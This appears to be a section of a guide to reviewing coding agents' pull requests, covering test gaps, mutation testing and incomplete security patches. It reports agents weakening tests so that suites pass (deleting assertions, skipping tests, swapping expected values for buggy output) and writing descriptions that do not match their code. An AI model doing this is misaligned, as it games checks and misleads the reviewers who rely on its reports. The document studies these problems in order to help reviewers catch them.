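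People merged only 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches between description and code, against 80.0% of the rest. This gap doesn't show that reviewers usually catch misleading descriptions. Over half of the serious mismatches came from GitHub Copilot, whose mismatched pull requests had an acceptance rate of 3.4%. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a patch isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some of these pull requests were unfinished. Reviewers could reject an empty patch without noticing a subtle mismatch. The rate of serious mismatches also varies between agents, from 8.7% for Copilot to 0.4% for Devin, so experience with one agent's descriptions is a poor guide to another's.

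### Reliance on AI and the skill of reviewing

A reviewer who always starts from the agent's account gets less practice at understanding changes on her own. None of these studies followed the same reviewers over time, so it is unknown whether this weakens her skill.

Rahman and colleagues see a risk that less knowledge of how a project works passes between people when they review AI-written changes, though the evidence is indirect. Programmers gain part of this knowledge through written review feedback. Respondents ranked eight review activities by time, with 1 for the activity that takes the most. For AI-written changes, running the code moved up from an average rank of 5.98 to 4.91, while writing feedback moved down from 5.25 to 6.06, and weighing the design moved down too. But ranks are relative, so if running the code takes more time and moves up, another activity must move down even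 if reviewers spend as many minutes on it as before.

The eye-tracking experiment showed that people can look harder at code when they know a model wrote it, but it covered a laboratory task rather than years of habit, so it doesn't settle the matter either. To test this properly, researchers would need to plant bugs in code, count how many the same reviewers find without help before and after a long period of heavy AI use, and compare the results with those of reviewers who used AI less.

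### Understanding a change, step by step

In practice, a reviewer understands a change when she can state what it should do before reading the agent's description, trace one normal and one boundary input through it, find the code that calls it, name what would break if it were wrong, and explain it without the agent's summary. Nobody has tested these checks together. Some draw on the studies above, and others come from practitioners' advice, such as GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*. GitHub sells a coding agent and an automated reviewer, and its guide overstates one piece of evidence. It says reviewers feel better about approving agents' code, but Huang and colleagues only classified the emotions in comments.

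The intended behaviour should come from the ticket or the person who wrote it. For the shop, the reviewer might write, "The report finishes when a customer has no orders, and the column shows ... for that customer." She can't complete the sentence, because the ticket only mentions a crash. If she had read the agent's description first, she might have filled in "zero" from it and never noticed the gap. Writing down the expected behaviour first is a precaution that takes little effort. The findings on mismatched descriptions support caution about the agent's account, but no study has compared reviewers who wrote down their expectations first with reviewers who didn't.

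She then traces a customer who spent 120 euros over four orders. The new condition doesn't apply, so the function still returns 30. A boundary input is one at the edge of what the code must handle. Here it is a customer with no spending and no orders, for whom the function now returns zero. Another useful test is a customer with 15 euros of spending but no orders, perhaps because someone deleted an order and left the payment. The old code would have crashed and exposed the bad record, but the patched code returns zero and hides it.

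GitHub recommends tracing the most critical path from input to output and trying zero, maximum and empty values. Among Rahman's respondents, 55.2% say that something close to tracing convinces them. The 385-developer experiment is a reason to trace complex code most carefully, but it didn't test whether tracing helps, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

The reviewer finds the callers by searching the project for the function's name, which leads her to the marketing program. GitHub advises a quick search for an existing equivalent whenever an agent adds a new helper function. Searching by name won't find the duplicates that Huang and colleagues looked for, because they do the same job under other names. To find those, she has to search for what the function does or ask a colleague who knows the project. Looking beyond the patch is the practice best supported by records of actual reviews,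 where Farrag shows that reviewers regularly point to existing code, but his figures don't measure how many defects such searches prevent.

Once the reviewer has found the callers, she can work out what the change would break. Customers with no orders would get vouchers at the next mailing, and the finance department would read their zeros as refunds. If she can't name any consequence, the change may be harmless, or she may have missed a caller. This step is advice, with some indirect evidence to support it. Among respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve, the most common reason (40.5%) was that the AI lacked knowledge of the project, and a reviewer has to use that knowledge to name consequences. Naming a consequence also gives her a specific question for the marketing team, so she doesn't have to block the patch over a vague doubt.

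Finally she explains the change in her own words: "A customer with no orders now has an average of zero, so the report finishes, but the marketing program must skip those customers itself." The agent's summary contains only the first half. Someone will need her explanation when the vouchers go out on Saturday night. GitHub suggests asking for a smaller pull request if the reviewer can't describe its purpose in one sentence. In Rahman's survey, 33.9% of reviewers wanted submitters to include a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" with AI-written pull requests, compared with 16.3% for human-written ones. About as many wanted a named maintenance owner for AI-written pull requests (12.6%) as for human-written ones (13.8%). No study shows that reviewers who can explain a patch catch more of its errors.

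## Finding the tests that are missing

A reviewer who has listed what a change should do can compare the list with the tests in the pull request. METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed every test, partly because tests catch mistakes only in behaviour that somebody thought to test. Many teams look for gaps with test coverage, the share of lines that at least one test executes. Low coverage is a useful warning, but high coverage is much weaker evidence of thorough testing than it looks.

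### A wrong discount with full coverage

Suppose the shop wants to give 10% off orders of 100 euros or more, and a coding agent writes this function:

```
def price_to_pay(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The agent adds two tests. One checks that an order of 50 euros costs 50, and the other checks that an order of 150 costs 135. Both pass. The first runs the condition and the last line, and the second runs the condition and the discount line. Together they run every line in the function, so its line coverage is 100%.

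The function is still wrong because `>` means "more than". A customer who spends exactly 100 euros pays 100 instead of 90. Orders of 99.99 and 100.01 euros get the right price, so only a test at exactly 100 exposes the error. Coverage can't reveal it, because coverage records which lines ran, not whether the tests checked the results. A test that called the function with 150 and checked nothing would add as much coverage as one that checked the price.

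Mutation testing gets closer to the problem. A tool makes a small deliberate error in the code, runs the tests and records whether any of them fail. Each altered copy of the program is a mutant. If a test fails, the tests have detected the mutant, and if they all pass, the mutant survives. Here are four mutants of the discount function:

| Deliberate change | Price for 50 | Price for 150 | Result |
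|---|---|---|---|
| `0.9` becomes `0.8` | 50 | 120 | Detected |
| `>` becomes `<` | 45 | 150 | Detected |
| `100` becomes `101` | 50 | 135 | Survives |
| `>` becomes `>=` | 50 | 135 | Survives |

Coverage is 100%, but the tests detect only half of the mutants, so the mutation score is 50%. Both surviving mutants go undetected because no test checks a price close to the threshold. The last mutant is the correct program, but a mutation tool can't establish that because it has only the code and the tests. It shows that the tests can't distinguish "more than 100" from "100 or more", and the reviewer has to read the request to find out which is right.

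An agent can also close the gap with a test that requires incorrect behavior. If asked to raise the mutation score, it might run the function with 100, get 100 back, and write a test that requires that result. The tests now detect the last mutant and the score rises to 75%, but correcting the function will break the new test.

### What the scores are worth

*Ockhamareto* (2026), a paper on generating tests, cites evidence that tests with higher mutation scores find more real faults. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, examined whether this holds for tests written by AI. They had 11 models write over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods, each with a faulty and a corrected version.

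When the models worked from the corrected code, coverage and mutation scores were somewhat useful for comparing models, but of little use for comparing sets of tests by the same model. When the models worked from the faulty code, coverage was no longer a reliable sign that the tests would find the fault. Mutation testing didn't apply because it requires tests that pass on the original code, and any test that exposes the fault fails on that code.

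The agent's code may be wrong, and the agent may have based its tests on that code, so the list of surviving mutants is usually more useful to a reviewer than the mutation score. Each survivor gives her a specific question to answer, such as what a customer should pay at exactly 100 euros.

Gaps like this are common even in well-known projects. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes an experiment with mutants from 145 pull requests to three Python libraries. The existing tests missed 41.4% of the mutants in SciPy, 46.0% in Qiskit and 84.0% in pandas. No test could detect the mutants that don't change what a program does, but new tests written by a language model detected 41% of the missed mutants in SciPy and Qiskit and 72% in pandas, so many of the gaps were real.

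Mutation testing is slower than measuring coverage because it has to rerun tests for each mutant. A reviewer without a mutation testing tool can do a little of it by hand, by changing one sign or number in the agent's code and rerunning the tests.

### How much of the new code tests execute

In most earlier studies of AI-written tests, researchers asked a model to write tests and then graded them. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) instead examines 4,882 pull requests that agents submitted to public projects, 4,350 in Python and 532 in Java. The paper doesn't report what instructions the agents had, so some users may have asked for tests and others may have told the agent not to write any.

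Of the 4,387 pull requests that changed the program itself, 50.4% changed no tests. Projects merged about 77% of these, compared with 62% of those that changed tests. The patches without tests may have been simpler, and in Java over a third of them were documentation work, so maintainers don't necessarily prefer patches without tests.

Dipongkor and colleagues measured coverage by running each project's whole test suite on the merged pull requests and counting only the lines the agent had added. If an agent adds 40 executable lines and the tests execute 30 of them, the patch's coverage is 75%. They then removed the agent's changes to the tests and ran the suite again. If coverage fell to 50%, the agent's test changes would account for 25 percentage points.

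| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| **All merged pull requests measured** | 213 | 1,664 |
| Added lines that existing tests execute | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| **Those in which the agent changed tests** | 64 | 605 |
| Coverage without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Coverage with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Share in which they raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |

The last row makes Java look worse than it is, because existing tests already executed every added line in 42.2% of the Java cases, so the agent's tests couldn't increase coverage of those lines. Python is more worrying, because 74.8% of the pull requests without a coverage gain included new tests, but those tests didn't execute any more of the agent's code.

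However, the Python figures may understate test coverage. Tests didn't execute 58.4% of the import lines that agents added. Python normally executes these lines as soon as it loads a file, so in many cases no test loaded the file. Some of these files may be scripts that nobody tests, but some tests may also have failed to start properly on the researchers' machines. Dipongkor and colleagues don't separate these two explanations.

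Error-handling code was the least tested. Tests missed 81.0% of the added error-handling lines in Python and 86.0% in Java, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. This is unsurprising, because a test has to cause the error first, for example by cutting off a connection halfway through a payment. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* recommends that reviewers prioritize these lines, which seems sensible because they may not run for months in ordinary use.

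### Tests by agents and tests by people

Dipongkor and colleagues had no human pull requests for comparison. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compares 6,582 pull requests that people made with agents to 3,122 that people made alone. Both groups changed tests about equally often, in 42.9% of the pull requests made with agents and 40.0% of those made by people alone.

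To compare quality, they counted test smells, features that make tests hard to understand or maintain, such as many checks in one test with no message to show which one failed. The differences between the groups were negligible. But test smells are a poor guide to whether tests catch mistakes. The two discount tests, for example, are short and clear but miss the bug.

A later, larger study by the same group changes part of this picture. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects and compared agents with people inside each project. The agents' pull requests came mostly from projects that test less, so pooling all the projects again made the two groups look alike, with tests changed in 60.1% of pull requests with agent involvement and 59.4% of those without. In a typical project, and for changes of the same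 size, the figures were 55.0% and 45.8%.

The agents' new tests were no worse than people's by most of the measures. Of the agents' tests, 6.4% contained no check of their own, compared with 10.6% of people's, though people's more frequent use of shared helper functions for checks may partly explain the gap. Among pull requests that changed both tests and program code, tests executed 51.3% of the new lines when an agent took part and 48.1% when none did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Low coverage is therefore probably not specific to agents, at least in Java. Some of the "human" pull requests may contain agents' work, since the researchers could identify agents only by the traces they leave, such as account names.

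The clearer difference is that agents modified and deleted existing tests less often than people did, although they added tests more often. A reviewer of an agent's patch should therefore ask which existing tests ought to have changed. Suppose the shop has a test at exactly 100 euros and later lowers the threshold to 80. The test still passes, because an order of 100 still gets the discount, but it no longer checks the threshold. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests like this one, which still pass without checking the updated behaviour.

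### Matching each behaviour to a test

The reviewer starts with the request and lists every behaviour it implies, including cases that it doesn't mention. She then looks for a test of each one. Suppose the discount request also asks for a button that lets managers switch the discount off. Her list might look like this:

| Behaviour | Case to test | Correct result | Test in the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
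| Small orders cost full price | 50 euros | 50 euros | Yes |
| Large orders get 10% off | 150 euros | 135 euros | Yes |
| The discount starts at 100 | 100 euros | 90 euros | None |
| It doesn't start earlier | 99.99 euros | 99.99 euros | None |
| An order arrives without a total | No value | The request doesn't specify | None |
| Only managers can switch it off | A cashier tries | Refusal, and the discount stays on | None |

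The third and fourth rows are boundary cases, the fifth is an error case and the last is a permission case. The reviewer should ask whoever wrote the request what should happen when the total is missing, because that has to be decided before it can be tested. She could ask the agent to write the other three tests, but she should supply the correct results herself, because otherwise the agent may take them from the faulty function.

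The permission test needs to check both that the cashier sees a refusal and that the discount stays on, since a program could show the refusal and switch the discount off anyway. Agents' tests often leave out the second check. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test-writing tasks, found that agents usually test what a function should do and rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged.

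She also has to read what each test checks, because its name can be misleading. One SWE Atlas task involved the function that processes incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a program for managing documents. GPT-5.4 wrote a test for messages the program had already seen, where the correct result was zero. The benchmark then replaced the whole function with a single instruction to return zero, and the test still passed. A test with a new message, which the function has to process, would have failed.

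Mocks can also hide a gap. A mock is a stand-in for part of the program that gives fixed answers during a test, so the shop can test a payment without charging a real card. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' commits that changed tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. Milanese and colleagues found no clear difference when they compared individual Java tests, so it is unclear how general the pattern is. Mocks are often reasonable, but if the test for the cashier replaces the permission check with a mock that always refuses, it doesn't test the real check.

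For a bug fix, the reviewer also needs a regression test, which fails if the bug comes back. Suppose an agent fixes the faulty discount by changing `>` to `>=` and adds a test at 150 euros. That test passes on both the old code and the new, so it is no evidence that the fix works. A test at 100 euros fails on the old code, which returns 100 instead of 90, and passes on the new. GitHub advises reviewers to require a test that fails on the old behaviour, and security teams similarly compare the old and new code using an input that triggers the vulnerability.

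She can check this in a few minutes by copying the new test into the old version of the code and running it there, then running it on the patched version. She should read the error from the first run to confirm that the bug caused the failure. A test that calls a helper function found only in the new version would fail on the old code even without the bug. A test can also fail on the old code because of the bug and pass on the patched version, yet still expect a result that nobody has approved, like the shop's average of zero.

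### Changes to existing tests and checks

A patch can also pass because the agent weakened the tests. GitHub's guide treats any weakening of the automated checks as a reason to block the pull request until someone justifies it. It suggests looking at these changes before reading any of the program's code, and asks whether:

- the minimum required coverage has changed
- the patch removes, renames or skips any tests
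- the checks have stopped running on some pull requests
- any check now runs only under new conditions.

Most of these changes are small and easy to overlook. For instance, adding `|| true` to the test command makes the server treat the step as successful even when tests fail.

Suppose the shop already has a test that requires a price of 90 euros for a 100-euro order, and an agent's patch breaks the discount. The agent could make the checks pass in several ways without repairing the discount. It could mark the test as skipped. It could delete the assertion, the line that compares the price with 90, and the test would still run the function, so coverage would stay at 100%. It could loosen the test to accept any price within ten euros of 90, including the wrong price of 100. Or it could replace the expected price of 90 with the program's output of 100.

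Any of these edits can also be legitimate. If the shop decides to start the discount above 100 euros, the expected price should change to 100. The reviewer therefore has to find the reason in the request and work out the new value herself. The agent's statement that it "updated the test to match current behaviour" doesn't justify the edit, because the current behaviour may be the bug.

Reviewers can find most of these edits by running the old tests with the old check settings on the new code. Any failure should correspond to something in the request. They can also compare how many tests ran and how many were skipped before and after the patch. When the checks are failing and the patch changes only test files, GitHub recommends asking for a smaller pull request, but it seems better to ask first why the tests are wrong.

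It isn't clear how often agents weaken tests. GitHub says that some do, but doesn't give a rate. Milanese and colleagues cite sources, including a 2025 Anthropic report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that document agents editing expected values or deleting tests so that the test suite passes. In their own data, agents' pull requests removed the last explicit check from 0.79% of the existing tests they modified, compared with 0.49% for people's pull requests. These removals were concentrated in a few projects, and some may be harmless cases where the check moved to a helper function. The researchers conclude that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than people do.

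Milanese and colleagues found that agents' pull requests deleted tests less often than people's. In a much smaller group of Java pull requests, Dipongkor and colleagues found that agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. But they selected this group because the agents' test changes hadn't raised coverage, and it contains at most 41 pull requests, so one or two large clean-ups could account for most of the deletions.

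Both sets of figures cover only merged pull requests, so they leave out any weakened tests that led a reviewer to reject the patch. They also don't measure how often an agent changes an expected value to a wrong one. Counting those cases would require working out the right value for each test, as the reviewer must when a patch changes the expected value from 90 to 100.

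## Security fixes that stop the crash but leave the flaw

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the developer's fix with a coding agent's for CVE-2022-1276, a publicly catalogued vulnerability in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. The agent's patch stops the original input from crashing mruby, which is the first thing most security teams would test, but it leaves the flaw in place and makes it harder to notice.

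### One wrong number in the compiler

mruby runs a program in two stages. A compiler translates the source code into simpler instructions, and a virtual machine then carries them out. The two must agree on how to pass arguments, the values that code hands to a function. If there are 14 or fewer, the compiler puts each argument in its own slot. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into an array (a list) and puts the array in a single slot. The virtual machine counts the arguments to decide which arrangement to expect.

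The flaw appears when a program replaces part of a string using 13 positional arguments, identified by their order, and one keyword argument, identified by its name. The replacement text is also an argument, so there are 15 in total, and the compiler should pack them. It counts only positional arguments when deciding whether to pack, so it should start packing at 13 when there is a keyword argument. The faulty line tests for 14, which is correct only without a keyword argument, so the compiler leaves all 15 arguments unpacked.

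The virtual machine counts 15 arguments, so it treats whatever is in the first slot, perhaps an ordinary number, as the address of an array. It then reads memory unrelated to the arguments.

Developers find such errors with a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory. The sanitizer then prints a report with a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program stopped. Here, those functions all belong to the virtual machine, because the compiler had already finished. The stack trace therefore shows where the error became visible but doesn't lead to its root cause, the faulty code that created it.

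The developer corrected the packing condition in the compiler. The agent instead made the virtual machine check, at the point of the crash, that the first slot holds an array. The table shows what happens in three calls, each with 13 positional arguments, a keyword argument and a value to assign.

| The call | Original mruby | Agent's patch | Developer's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces part of a string | Crashes | No crash, but the arguments are still unpacked | Correct |
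| Does the same, but the first argument is itself an array | Wrong result, no error | Wrong result, no error | Correct |
| Replaces part of an array | Reads the wrong memory | Reads the wrong memory | Correct |

The patch in the last row is incomplete because the virtual machine has several routines that read arguments, and the agent added its check to only one of them. An attacker can no longer exploit the flaw with strings but can still do so with arrays.

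The middle row is worse in one way because nothing crashes. The agent's check finds an array in the first slot, as it should, and lets the call through. But this array is only the first of the 15 arguments. The virtual machine unpacks it as if it were the whole set and calculates a result from the wrong values.

Someone who read only the agent's patch might well approve it, because checking that a value is an array before using it as one is sensible, and nothing in the added lines is wrong. The mistake is in a compiler file that the patch doesn't change.

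### What one crashing input proves

Security researchers call an input that triggers a vulnerability a proof-of-concept input, because it proves that the flaw exists. It also makes an obvious regression test, like the order of exactly 100 euros that exposed the faulty discount.

SEC-bench, an earlier benchmark, has 300 public vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs and tests each patch with a single proof-of-concept input. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed for 97.3% of the vulnerabilities. Shen and colleagues found two reasons to distrust that score.

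One concern is that the models may have memorised the fixes, which are public and, as with SWE-bench Verified, may have been in their training data. The researchers scored each agent's patch for similarity to the developer's, with 60% of the score for the wording of the edits and 40% for the structure and data flow of the surrounding code. They counted anything above 0.75 as probably memorised. On average, 25% of the patches by three agents scored above that, compared with 11% when the same models worked without an agent's tools. A memorised fix may be good, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

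The other reason is that agents often put their fixes in functions on the stack trace. Codex changed such a function in 81% of its patches. That is often the right place, but in 92 of the 300 tasks the developer had made the fix elsewhere. In those tasks, 64% of Codex's patches changed functions on the trace and still passed.

Shen and colleagues published PatchBench in September 2026 to remove both advantages. It has 213 tasks from 32 projects, and in every task the developer's fix is outside the functions on the stack trace. They also compared the functions running when the program first reached the faulty code with those running at the crash, and kept a task only if at most half of the different functions across the two lists appeared on both. For example, lists of four and five functions with three in common contain six different functions, so exactly half are shared and the task could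 be kept.

To prevent copying from memory, they moved each old vulnerability into the newest version of the project that could take it, then renamed variables and rearranged the surrounding code. The share of apparently memorised patches fell to nearly zero. They also wrote a reference patch for each task by hand, because some of the developers' own fixes had missed the root cause or included unrelated changes.

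### Crashing inputs and ordinary inputs

PatchBench tests each patch on inputs from fuzzers, which are programs that generate and try large numbers of altered inputs. One fuzzer started from the known crashing input and explored nearby paths through the code for ten minutes, and another searched more widely for another ten minutes.

The researchers sorted the inputs into two groups. Inputs that crashed the vulnerable program but not the one with the reference patch became extra security tests. Inputs that crashed neither became tests of semantic correctness, meaning that a patch removes the fault and keeps the program's intended behaviour on all valid inputs. On these inputs, an agent's version had to run without memory errors and give the same output as the reference version. It also had to pass every project test that the reference version passed.

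The table shows results for five of the 11 agents and the average for all 11. "Solved" means a patch passed everything. OpenHands is an open-source agent that can run models from different companies.

| Agent | Passes the original input | Passes all crashing inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
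| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Reviewers need to know what share of the patches that stop the original crash are still wrong. Codex produced about 207 such patches, and 81 of them (39%) failed a later test. Whether patches stop the original crash is also a poor basis for choosing between agents, since GPT-5's patches do so far more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash's, but GPT-5 solves slightly fewer tasks.

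When the researchers raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, Codex's score rose only from 59.2% to 61.5% and then stopped improving. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

These rates are for hard cases. PatchBench leaves out every vulnerability that a developer fixed in a function on the stack trace, and such vulnerabilities made up about two thirds of SEC-bench. A reviewer who handles a normal mix of security patches should expect an error rate lower than 39%, though nobody has measured how much lower. The agents also ran at medium reasoning effort, and companies have since released stronger models.

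The tests could wrongly reject an acceptable patch that behaves differently from the reference, so Shen and colleagues read all 18 Codex patches that had failed only the comparison of outputs. All 18 were wrong. However, 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every test still left part of the root cause in place. Counting those as failures would lower Codex's score from 59.2% to about 55%.

### How the patches go wrong

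In about half of its 81 failures, Codex added a check that was too narrow, as in mruby. In one task, the chemistry library RDKit wrote past the end of a list. Codex enlarged the list just before the overflow, but other inputs could still carry the same bad values into different lists further on.

Some patches make the program safe but change its results. assimp, a library that loads 3D models, had a loop that skipped an invalid face (one of the flat surfaces that make up a model) without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow but changed the number of faces the library returned. Any program that relied on that number would get the wrong one, without an error.

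An agent can also remove the crash by removing the feature. In nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, an agent called Buttercup deleted the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections. Deleting code is sometimes the right fix. For example, if a program frees the same memory twice, the second attempt may need to be deleted. Less often, agents added a check so broad that the program rejected valid inputs.

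Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) produced similar errors. DARPA, a research agency of the US military, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source projects with 63 planted vulnerabilities. Most of these vulnerabilities were written for the competition so that no model could have seen the fixes.

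Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later ran two simpler agents on all 63 vulnerabilities. The automatic checks were fairly ordinary: the program had to build, the proof-of-concept input had to stop working, and the project's functional tests had to pass. Claude Code produced patches that passed every check for 53 vulnerabilities, but two experts read them and rejected those for 20 (38%) as semantically incorrect. MultiRetrieval, a basic patching agent, passed the checks on 57, and the experts rejected 26 (46%).

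The stronger systems in the competition itself did better but still made many mistakes. Patch accuracy was 83.8% for Team Atlanta, the winner, and 79.2% for Trail of Bits, the runner-up, so 16% to 21% of their patches were wrong. Shellphish reached 100%, though Zhang and colleagues suspect that it filtered strictly and happened to patch easier flaws. Two other finalists scored only 31.7% and 23.3%, mainly because they submitted bursts of invalid patches for one or two challenges, so their scores reflect strategy as much as skill. Competition accuracy also isn't quite the same measure as the experts' verdicts on Claude Code and MultiRetrieval.

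All of these systems date from 2025, and MultiRetrieval ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, so PatchBench is better evidence about current agents. But the AIxCC results show that the problem also occurs with flaws that weren't chosen for being far from the crash, and the experts' notes explain what automatic checks miss.

Several programs in the competition had an infinite loop, and agents often capped the number of repetitions, which stopped the hang without correcting the loop. In commons-compress, a library for compressed files, a malicious archive could contain a link that pointed outside the folder where it belonged. The library only needed to check where each link led, but one patch also rewrote relative links as absolute ones, which would break if someone moved the folder. In systemd, which manages services on Linux, a patch removed an instruction that freed memory, which caused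 a memory leak.

The agents lacked knowledge they needed to patch Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. A network packet includes its own length, but an attacker can falsify that number. Some patches used it instead of a length the program had already verified. A Wireshark maintainer would probably notice this mistake, but a general programmer might not.

### Reading a security patch

A reviewer can look for the root cause by working backwards from the crash. In the mruby case, she would ask why the first slot didn't hold an array and which code should have put one there, which leads to the compiler. If the patch changes only functions on the stack trace, she should ask the submitter to explain why the fault begins there. It may well begin there, but if it doesn't, a local check can still be worth merging as a stopgap for a few days while attackers are using the flaw, as long as somebody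 keeps the ticket open.

The reviewer's next job is to find sibling code paths, which are other parts of the program that rely on the same mistaken assumption. In mruby, these are the other routines that read arguments. In shadowsocks, a tool for getting around internet censorship, one large function had five overflows at different points. Some systems in the AIxCC final detected the pattern and fixed all five at once, including overflows for which they had no crashing input. A reviewer can do the same by identifying the kind of mistake the patch corrects and searching for it elsewhere.

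She can test both conclusions with variant inputs. Fuzzing from the known crash is quick if the project already has a fuzzer set up. In PatchBench, ten minutes of it produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with four from general fuzzing for the same time. Without a fuzzer, she can alter the original input by hand, one feature at a time. For mruby, she might replace the string with an array, make the first argument an array, and try 12 and 14 positional arguments. Two of those changes expose faults in the agent's patch.

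To check that a patch preserves behaviour, a reviewer runs ordinary inputs through the old and new versions and compares the outputs. The most useful inputs are valid ones that run through the code near the flaw. The project's tests do some of this but not enough, even when their coverage is high. When Shen and colleagues left out the output comparison and kept all their other checks, the share of tasks the agents appeared to solve rose by 8.1 percentage points.

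The researchers could compare each patch with a correct reference version. A reviewer doesn't have one, so she has to compare the patch with the vulnerable version, and a good fix sometimes changes the output on purpose. For example, the developer's patch for mruby changes the result whenever the first argument is an array, because the old result was wrong. The reviewer should be able to explain each difference in output.

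Automatic versions of these checks caught many bad patches that passed a test with a single input, but none of these studies tested whether reviewers who follow the same steps catch more bad patches. Zhang and colleagues also observe that the more accurate AIxCC systems tended to use several crashing inputs, fuzzing after the patch, or a language model's critique of the patch.

Running Claude Code on all 63 AIxCC vulnerabilities cost $119.53 in model fees, but reviewing its patches took the experts a week of work. At that price, almost anyone can produce security patches, and the work falls to whoever has to review them.

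### How Google checks patches before maintainers see them

Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed open-source projects for free since 2016 and found tens of thousands of bugs, but until recently it left the fixes to maintainers. In July 2026, Google connected it to CodeMender, a security agent from Google DeepMind. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how the two work together.

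When OSS-Fuzz finds a vulnerability, it passes the crash details and the surrounding source code to CodeMender, which explores several possible causes in parallel and writes a patch. Google then tests the patch in an isolated environment to confirm that the program compiles, the crash is gone and the functional tests still pass. A Google engineer reads the patch before a maintainer does. The service covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs for now. Projects can opt out, and Google says it sends nothing to those that restrict AI-written code.

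The tests in the isolated environment are similar to those that 20 of Claude Code's 53 AIxCC patches passed despite being wrong. But *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) says CodeMender also uses fuzzing, differential testing (comparing the behaviour of two versions of a program) and a language model that examines the changes to the code for unintended effects. In one example, the crash report showed a memory overflow, but CodeMender found that the fault was in how the program kept track of nested XML elements. The problem is similar to the one in mruby, though the company chose this example and would naturally pick one that went well.

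Popa and Flynn reported that open-source projects accepted 72 fixes from CodeMender in its first six months, all of which human researchers had reviewed first. They didn't report how many patches the researchers or maintainers rejected. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the automatic checks are now reliable or the reviewers are catching most of the bad patches.

Kilian and Ingram explain that Google's engineers review its AI-written patches before sending them to maintainers, who already receive many such patches that take more effort to assess than they are worth. It seems right that Google does this review first, since it chose to generate the patches and has far more staff than most projects. A Google engineer can judge whether a patch fixes the root cause but may not know how people use the library, so the maintainer still has to decide whether the patched behaviour is acceptable.

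Google calls this review a temporary measure for the test phase. Even PatchBench's checks, which are stricter than most, let through some Codex patches that left part of the flaw in place. If the engineers stop reading patches before automatic checks get better at catching such errors, maintainers will receive faulty patches under Google's name.

### More findings than fixes

OpenAI's Codex Security is an agent that a team connects to its own code. It looks for vulnerabilities, tries to reproduce them in an isolated environment and proposes patches for the team to review. Anthropic's Project Glasswing instead gives selected companies and open-source maintainers responsible for important software access to Claude Mythos, a model that is especially good at finding vulnerabilities, so that they can fix their software before attackers have similar tools.

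Agents can find flaws faster than people can safely fix them. In the AIxCC final, the systems found 25 real, previously unknown vulnerabilities in addition to the planted ones, but patched only 12 of them. Fixing a flaw is harder than finding it because the fix has to work for every input, while a single input is enough to expose the flaw.

Companies have had to expand their patching work since then. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws that Mythos had exposed, according to a CNBC report cited in *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026).

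These numbers measure effort and output, not how many known flaws remain unfixed, but they do show the pressure on reviewers. Delay is dangerous because attackers may find the same flaw with similar tools, but a hurried patch may break something or leave the flaw open. Until November 2026, the risk of a faulty patch was mostly a concern in benchmarks.

### The outages of November 2026

Four large American organisations had serious technical failures within six days. Microsoft's email and other services failed on 12 November. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the country the next day. On 16 November customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble making payments, and on 17 November a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down.

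In Fortune, Forlini linked the NSA and bank failures to badly applied security patches, citing a spokesperson for Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee. The Washington Sun had cited three unnamed people who said that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress the same thing. Stanciuc notes that her publication, The Next Web, had not verified that report.

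In these accounts, AI models found the flaws and organisations then hurried to install fixes. Nobody claims that an AI agent wrote the patches. Forlini's phrase "AI-driven patches" is easy to misread, but her article doesn't establish who wrote them. The outages are therefore at most evidence about hasty patching, not about the quality of agents' code.

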